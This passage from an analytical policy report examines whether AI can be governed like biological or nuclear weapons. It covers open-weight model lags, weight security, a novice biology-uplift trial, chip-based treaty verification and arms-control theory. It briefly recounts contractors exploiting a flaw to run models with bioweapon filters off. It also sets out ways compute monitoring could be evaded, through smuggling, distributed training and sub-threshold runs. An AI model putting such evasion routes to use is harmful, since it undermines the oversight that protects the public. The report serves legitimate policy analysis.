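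The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the long attack. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

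Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months where the questions were secret but only four to six where they were public, probably because developers tune their models, on purpose or by accident, to public questions. If so, the lower estimates make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. All these measurements also start from the closed model's release date. Companies usually have the model for some time before that, so the gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one is wider.

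The gap between open-weight and closed models may also stop shrinking. AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models. Even so, a gap of a few months is short by the standards of arms control.

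A lag in release dates is also different from a delay in harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the date an open-weight model catches up with closed models, the time people take to switch to it, and the moment somebody uses it for attack or defence. A criminal who already gets what he needs from an older model gains nothing when a better one appears, and a patient criminal may lose little by waiting four months for a free equivalent. But defenders can use those months too, and AISI treats the gap as preparation time for organisations with access to the best closed models.

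None of these lags was measured with a biology test, and AISI says its results do not carry over to other fields. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

### Guarding the weights before release

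Closed models stay closed only while their developers keep the weights secure. The usual standard for judging that security is a report by the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defines five levels of protection. A developer at level three can keep out criminal gangs, but only levels four and five are meant to withstand hackers working for a government.

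No leading developer appears to have reached level four. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its safeguards did not cover government hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no other leading developer's did either.

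Recent break-ins suggest that the concern is justified. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, published in September 2026. In the spring, a few workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for weeks before an outside tip alerted the company.

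A company that serves a leading model to millions of customers has to load copies of the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and many of its engineers need some kind of access. That makes the weights harder to guard than a single file in a vault, but only a handful of companies have such files to protect. Biology has no equivalent small group, because dangerous microbes exist in many laboratories and in nature, and nobody could put the skills of every trained microbiologist under guard.

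Theft of model weights, like theft of microbes, cannot be detected by taking inventory. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium and find that some is missing, but a scientist can take a few cells from a flask and leave it as full as before, and a hacker can copy a model and leave the original in place. The owner of the weights can still look for suspicious network traffic.

### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

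If AI could teach people what Stepnogorsk's staff had to learn from visiting specialists, biology would lose much of its natural protection and become more like AI. Tests of knowledge suggest that this might be happening. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions, many with images, on practical problems in virology laboratories, and was meant to measure tacit knowledge as well as facts. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise finds that models now outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

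These results show how well a model answers questions, but not what a beginner can do with the answers. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what is important and described it in the right terms, but a beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know that anything is wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The earlier hands-on studies that they knew of were short or had ten or fewer participants. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google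 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know who had used AI.

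The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. AI made no detectable difference. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

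Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People with AI thought it less helpful at the end than they had in the second week, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and chemicals to use, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

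The trial's null result is weak evidence because the trial had little chance of finding an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the three core tasks together, the top of the range was 2.35, which would mean about one beginner in six finishing with AI, compared with one in fifteen in the internet group. The trial therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely, at least for models of that date, but an effect large enough to concern a security agency remains possible.

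The set-up was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But the participants had to work alone and could not study between sessions, restrictions that a real group would not have faced.

### Sceptics and believers

This trial gives some support to sceptics about AI and biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel had argued for years that commentators overrate written information, and here the chatbot had little effect on whether beginners finished. Much of what held back Iraq was also beyond any adviser's power to fix, such as scientists who were too frightened to tell their bosses the truth. In her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests putting more emphasis on how little biological weapons offer for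 what they cost to develop. Loud warnings that AI has made them easy to develop could instead tempt people to try.

But the trial also produced evidence against the sceptics. More than half the people without AI used websites and videos to learn to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say that this challenges the assumption that such skills depend on mentors. Five people with no real experience completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without AI. Some of the skill that Polanyi would have called tacit may only be hard to put into text, and a video can show it well enough.

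Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane are among those who think the barrier is falling. They write in the same Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that advances in biotechnology are putting catastrophic harm within reach of more people. People who hold this view can point out that the trial tested mid-2025 models, which are now well behind. The strongest general model available to participants was GPT-5, which arrived partway through the trial and scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores just under 152. Anyone can now download a model about as capable as the best one in the trial, and closed models have advanced further.

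AI is also getting better at the kind of help that beginners lacked. On an Epoch AI test of questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the top score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. This is only suggestive, because furniture assembly tolerates mistakes much better than cell culture does. Still, a model that can spot mistakes by looking at someone's work can help more like a specialist at the next bench would than a model that answers typed questions.

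The two sides are partly talking about different people. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns beginners and badly run organisations. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice, and Hong and colleagues think this may explain why other studies have found that AI speeds up professional researchers' work. AI's most likely early effect is therefore to make people with some skill more capable, before it turns novices into experts. That would be less alarming than anyone being able to make a weapon, but there are many trained biologists, and the 2001 anthrax letters showed that one of them could carry out a deadly attack.

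Current evidence suggests that AI has lowered the skill barrier somewhat but has not removed it. The mid-2025 trial is the best guide to what beginners can do, but models have changed since then and a repeat could give a different result. If beginners did better, the leak of a capable model would matter for biological weapons as well as for AI, because anyone with the weights could use them to make up for some of the skill they lack.

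### Before and after a leak

The difference between files and skills helps an AI agency before a dangerous model is released or stolen and hurts it afterward. Before release, the model exists only on machines that its developer controls, and an agency could demand that the few companies with such models guard them properly. After release or theft, AI spreads much faster than biological capability, because anyone who receives the weights needs only some chips and a competent engineer to run them, and can pass copies to any number of others.

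Protecting one company's model weights only helps until another developer freely releases an equally capable model. At the current lag, perfect protection would delay the free availability of similar abilities by roughly four to seven months, or longer if the developers behind that company also kept their weights closed. Secure storage would therefore help much more if every developer near the front had to use it than if only a few careful ones did. An agency would have to apply the rule before a model's release, because an inspector who arrived afterwards would have no way of finding the copies already made.

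## Computer chips: a controllable input that biology lacks

A developer must train a model before it has any weights to guard, and training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Governments could count these chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. This is the main objection to comparing AI with biology. A government trying to track its neighbour's anthrax would have nothing similar to count, because bacteria multiply, unlike chips, and the fermenters that grow them also make vaccines.

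Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, use "excludability" to mean how far someone can restrict access to a resource. An excludable input is one that people need to make a technology and that its suppliers, or their governments, can withhold. Plutonium and enriched uranium are the standard examples. Chips are the best candidate in AI because their supply depends on so few companies. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI's other main inputs are data and algorithms, which people can copy.

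Horowitz and Kahn, who consider chips a poor analogue for uranium, point out that export controls give the excluded country a reason to develop substitutes, so the controls delay the technology's spread but cannot stop it permanently. The value of chips to an AI agency depends heavily on how long the delay lasts.

### How chip-based verification would work

Suppose that several governments agree that nobody may start a training run above a certain size without permission. They measure size in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. Inspectors could use chips to check compliance in four steps:

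1. Register the chips. Factories report the serial number of every advanced chip, and owners report each sale, move and disposal. The number made should equal the number that owners hold or have scrapped.
2. Locate the large data centres. Governments declare their own and look for undeclared ones elsewhere, using satellite images, electricity use and the records of companies that supply power and cooling equipment.
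3. Compare declared with observed use. Operators declare what their chips have been doing, and inspectors compare this with power use, network traffic or logs on the chips.
4. Inspect. Inspectors visit declared sites to count chips and look for tampering, and follow up suspicions about other sites.

Counting a site's chips shows the most computing it could have done. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) takes about 32,000 chips 90 days. A site with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years, so inspectors could rule it out without asking what its owner was working on. They can't rule out a biological laboratory by its size, because a small one can grow a dangerous germ as well as a large one can.

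A site with 32,000 chips is harder to judge, because it may only be answering customers' questions. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a technical body limit how fast chips can send data to one another. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would hamper training but still allow finished models to run.

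Other proposals borrow directly from nuclear inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing data centres with their building plans, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to find any hidden rooms full of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have the parties jointly monitor the entrances, so that nobody could carry chips in or out unnoticed, and install inspectors' cameras inside.

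### The argument from nuclear arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, knew of no earlier work that closely examined what nuclear verification implies for AI. The study covers non-proliferation treaties, US arms limitation agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. But these systems faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and a government that cheated successfully might have kept it secret. Baker's partial answer is that countries usually want a bomb for deterrence or prestige, which gives them a reason to reveal it.

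Baker also considers a treaty requiring chips to have built-in verification mechanisms, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It would face objections about secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, but Baker argues that negotiators overcame comparable objections in the nuclear case. He estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards, or lower, if the rules covered only very large training projects in data centres.

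This optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited system early, with powers they could expand, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The Americans and Soviets accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

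The biggest failure Baker describes is the IAEA's early focus on declared sites, which let Iraq run a secret programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and partly because they thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel supply. Baker notes that the second assumption was true at the time but later became false. Chip-based verification depends on a similar assumption, that nobody can train a dangerous model without a large number of hard-to-get chips.

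Baker's argument shows that such a system might be workable, but it addresses much less whether governments would want it. In 2023 Baker thought governments would probably tolerate less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority.

### What exists and what is still a design

The narrow supply chain and many of the simpler tools already exist. Large data centres have fences, cameras and software that records what their chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible within two years. But no international register of AI chips exists, and no treaty gives inspectors the right to enter a data centre and count them. The secure logs are mostly still at the research stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry and chips that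 block training beyond a set amount, but acknowledges that some of its mechanisms aren't ready to use, especially those that require hardware changes.

Companies have begun to disclose some information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among different kinds of work, and promises outside evaluators access to internal systems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log all its chip use by purpose and publish the totals. They admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to show whether a company has shifted most of its chips away from research, but it would not rule out a secret training run.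 If the error is a share of total compute, a company with a million H100s could hide about 60,000 chips, almost twice as many as the 10²⁶ run needs.

Lawmakers have also adopted compute thresholds, though to trigger domestic rules. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. American officials chose 10²⁶ for the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 before companies had to comply. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, which would be a lot for a regulator to examine closely.

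### How fast the required compute falls

The IAEA sets fixed thresholds for how much nuclear material is a concern, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Skilled engineers can build one with somewhat less, but physics sets a minimum. There is no known minimum for the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability, and the amount keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms and training methods.

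Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models released years apart. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate continued, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall as follows:

| Time from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
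|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 1 year | 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 5,400 |
| 2 years | 10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 900 |
| 3 years | 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ | about 150 |

A site with 32,000 chips uses as much electricity as a town, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. But a cluster of 150 would fit in a large room. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so a project could use fewer.

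The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After three years, the run would still take about 1,200 chips at the threefold rate, while at the sixtyfold rate a single chip could finish it in two weeks, which is hard to believe. Part of the spread comes from the choice of models to compare. If a developer trained a model wastefully, others can match it with much less compute, which looks like rapid algorithmic progress.

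It is also doubtful that the same rate applies to small projects. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such improvements, a project with 150 chips will benefit less than the table suggests, and inspectors will have longer than three years.

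Thresholds based on training also miss the other main use of chips, which is running finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds none that imposes any duty for running a model, even though a model often does better with more computing time to reason. A developer can also stay below a threshold by starting from somebody else's model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally.

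Some leading models have already fallen below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records. A rule that applied only above the threshold would have missed some of the best models in the world. This is a much more immediate problem than what a group with 150 chips might do in 2029.

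Regulators can lower the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This keeps the rule up to date, but each reduction subjects more sites and more harmless projects to inspection, and inspectors eventually have to try to monitor ordinary university clusters.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss, so it would capture progress that a count of operations misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Three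 successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Loss is also harder for inspectors to measure, because they need the developer's cooperation, whereas they can estimate a data centre's compute from outside.

### Smuggled chips and scattered clusters

Small diversions of chips matter more when a dangerous project needs fewer of them. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 150 chips fill only 19 servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes American prosecutions over alleged smuggling through Southeast Asia using relabelled goods and seemingly legitimate companies. One inspection in these cases involved 2,107 servers. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that chips also reached universities that the United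 States had barred from buying them.

Nvidia's own checks have been criticized. In a November 2026 letter, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the US Justice Department to investigate whether the company kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips to China, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

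Chinese-owned companies don't always need smugglers to get advanced chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies had Chinese owners. A register that recorded only the buyer's address would show just that those chips were in California, so it would also need to record who controlled the company and who was using the machines.

These cases are strong evidence that export paperwork fails to keep track of chips, but weaker evidence against a full verification system, because the smugglers did not have to evade one. If owners had to account for every serial number and inspectors could ask to see the chips, someone who resold a server would have to explain where it had gone. Chips that left the factories before the register began would still be a problem, and so would the volume of production. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips,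 shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An undeclared group of 150 H100s would be less than one part in ten thousand of that quarter's output from one supplier.

Much of this hardware is legal but is not used by the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated in May 2026 that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Inspectors who visited only those developers would miss the rest, including machines that a small company could rent.

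A developer might also divide a training run among several sites. Chips in one building normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, but newer methods let separate clusters work on their own and combine their results less often. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that this makes hidden clusters harder to find, since each can be small. These methods would also weaken the draft treaty's limits on connection speeds. Tracking chips from the factory would still help, because spreading them out doesn't reduce the total number needed. It also doesn't reduce the number of people who might report the project.

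### Whether the frontier stays expensive

Defenders of chip-based verification can reply that more efficient training also helps the leading developers. A company that learns to train last year's model with a sixth of the compute can use the rest to train something better. Developers seem to be doing this, since they keep building larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. As long as the most capable models come from sites like Colossus 2, inspectors will have few sites to visit.

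Kaplan's disclosure may weaken this reply. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for international agreements based on compute. According to the thread, one plan for slowing AI would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, some of those clusters may be too small to find.

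Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, answered that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the year's models, so the strongest could still have taken more compute. He guessed that the first version of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public line, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if this year's better algorithms cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶, and later versions would take more. His numbers are guesses, but the most capable models probably still need the most compute, though possibly much less than the people who set the existing thresholds assumed.

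The reply applies to dangers from whichever model is most advanced, but not to a fixed ability such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Such an ability may start out like nuclear technology, when only a company with tens of thousands of chips can produce it. As training gets cheaper, the ability becomes more like biotechnology, within reach of many organisations that inspectors cannot list. This could also happen suddenly if a developer released the model's weights.

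The speed of this change depends on the smallest cluster inspectors can find. If they could reliably find every cluster with at least 1,000 H100s, then at Ho and colleagues' rate they would lose track of a 10²⁶ capability in just under two years. An agency could use that time to prepare defences, or to get other controls working before the ability became common. But two years would be a short time to negotiate a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after governments began signing it.

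## Why some dual-use technologies resist inspection: distinguishability and integration

Inspectors could count chips to find where a large training run might be under way, but a government would have to let them in, and they would see more than chips. Two political science papers examine this problem across the history of arms control. The later one also tries to explain why inspectors check for chemical weapons but not biological ones, even though the chemical and biotechnology industries are both private, widespread and dual-use.

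### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an arms race is expensive for both, because of the risks of inspection. A state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by allowing inspections, but states often refuse because the rival could also learn things that would help it in a war.

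Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so no deal is possible.

Their mathematical model also covers agreements without inspections, where each state relies on its own spies and satellites. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains and losses, such an agreement can work if

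[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the largest expected penalty possible under the deal, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. The deal then needs a 44% chance of detection to hold if the weapon is worth 60 to the cheater, and an 11% chance if it is worth 30. If the weapon is worth only 20, the deal holds without monitoring.

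If spies and satellites are not enough, states need inspections, and the risk of allowing them depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The inspectors never got enough access to reassure the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count.

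The arms races in these cases and the Cold War account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but other disputes also divided those rivals.

### What makes a technology hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of this trade-off depends partly on the technology's distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect cheating, and when integration is high, that monitoring exposes more secrets.

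They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical properties, such as size, shape and materials. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a germ looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
- The development pathway, or how far military and civilian developers use the same equipment and methods.
- Deployment patterns. By the 1970s, the superpowers kept many long-range missiles in underground silos but launched civilian rockets from open pads.
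- Speed of conversion, or how quickly a state could turn the civilian version into a weapon.

Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of developing and deploying each additional unit, and cheap technologies tend to spread. An inspector who examines a widely used technology may discover weaknesses in other weapons that rely on it, or in anything else the army keeps in the same building. Inspectors who visit a civilian factory can also learn how much the country could produce in wartime.

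Combining the two properties gives four situations:

| | Low distinguishability | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear fuel production | States face few technical obstacles to a deal. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 |
| High integration | States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: space technology since 1970 | Inspections would expose a lot, but states need few of them. Example: warships |

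Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-left cell the "dead zone".

### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases. They used histories and government documents to grade each case high or low on distinguishability, and separately on military and civilian integration. Then they checked whether states had signed an agreement, what monitoring it included and whether negotiators had complained of the problems the theory predicts.

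Only five cases fell in the dead zone, where a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology produced an arms control treaty. Two cases were easy to distinguish and little integrated, the easiest combination. Six were hard to distinguish but little integrated, and the remaining 16 were easy to distinguish but highly integrated. States often reached agreements in those 16 cases, but they relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go.

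The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose distinguishability or integration changed over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed limits on missiles. Relations and spy satellites had also improved by then, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasised the differences between missiles and space rockets, which supports the explanation based on technology.

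Space technology became harder to inspect as it developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting bomb from the ground. During the 1970s, spacecraft became more versatile and armies came to depend on satellites. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on a ban failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed during inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

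Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, since the same plants can make fuel for reactors and for bombs. But an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but raised no wider military objection.

Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes, all else being equal, so their study can't show how much technology matters compared with politics, or how likely any particular treaty is. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to agree. The chances of a treaty could therefore change for political reasons even if the technology's distinguishability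 and integration stayed the same.

### Biotechnology in the dead zone

Volpe applied the theory to biology in a 2024 essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Peaceful and hostile projects use much the same germs and equipment. Turning an agent into a usable weapon is still difficult, but the underlying research can shift quickly from peaceful to hostile purposes. Biology also became highly integrated as companies learned to engineer organisms. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000. Inspectors could learn these companies' secrets, or study a country's defences against disease and help an enemy get round them.

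The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for this theory, which predicts that agreements in the dead zone will be nearly impossible. Vaynman and Volpe rate the case as moderate support because the treaty has no inspections and the Soviet Union violated it undetected for years. They suggest that the United States accepted the treaty because American officials saw little military value in germs and assumed that Moscow would have little reason to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is the situation where G is too small to require monitoring. Soviet leaders evidently valued G more highly.

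The theory therefore explains the treaty's lack of inspectors better than it explains the treaty's existence. It is also hard to refute with cases like this one, because having no treaty would have supported it and a badly verified treaty mostly supports it too. A dead-zone treaty with successful inspections would be clear evidence against the theory, but none exists.

Volpe draws two alternatives to verified treaties from other technologies in the dead zone. One is for states to control a narrow part of the technology that is easier to recognise. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, nearly all of which were military. But smaller drones took over the market, and by 2012 the rules covered only 7% of drone systems. A compute threshold for AI could similarly lose coverage as algorithms improve.

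States can also regulate behaviour instead of possession. The United States has promoted a norm against anti-satellite tests that destroy satellites, because any country with the right tracking equipment can see the debris. But other states can respond only after the damage is done. This is a much bigger problem in biology, where the damage could be an epidemic and investigators might struggle to show that it wasn't natural. Volpe therefore also wants stronger international means of tracing biological attacks to their source.

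### Problems with the coding

Vaynman and Volpe rate chemistry and biology the same, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put chemistry in the cell with nuclear technology and biology in the dead zone. They chose between the cells based on whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in the negotiations. Chemical companies were used to regulation and had fewer valuable secrets left by the 1990s, so governments could persuade them to accept inspectors. Biotechnology companies had more secrets to protect and strongly opposed inspections.

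This account of why the two treaties differ is plausible, but it relies on evidence from the negotiations whose outcome the theory is supposed to explain. An analyst with only the grades could not have predicted which industry would accept inspectors. For an AI agency, this suggests that how old an industry's secrets are and how much experience it has with regulation may matter as much as how widely people use its products.

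The dates are also a problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe grade biology as highly integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but they say the decisive change was genetic engineering, which arrived in 1973, a year after the Convention opened for signature. If biology was still little integrated in 1972, it belonged with nuclear technology, and the theory should have predicted inspections. Drug companies were already growing microbes on a large scale, so the high grade is defensible. But the low value that American officials put on germ weapons, and Soviet hostility to inspectors, seem to explain the 1972 treaty better than integration does. Integration more convincingly explains the later failure to add inspections, when the drug industry objected.

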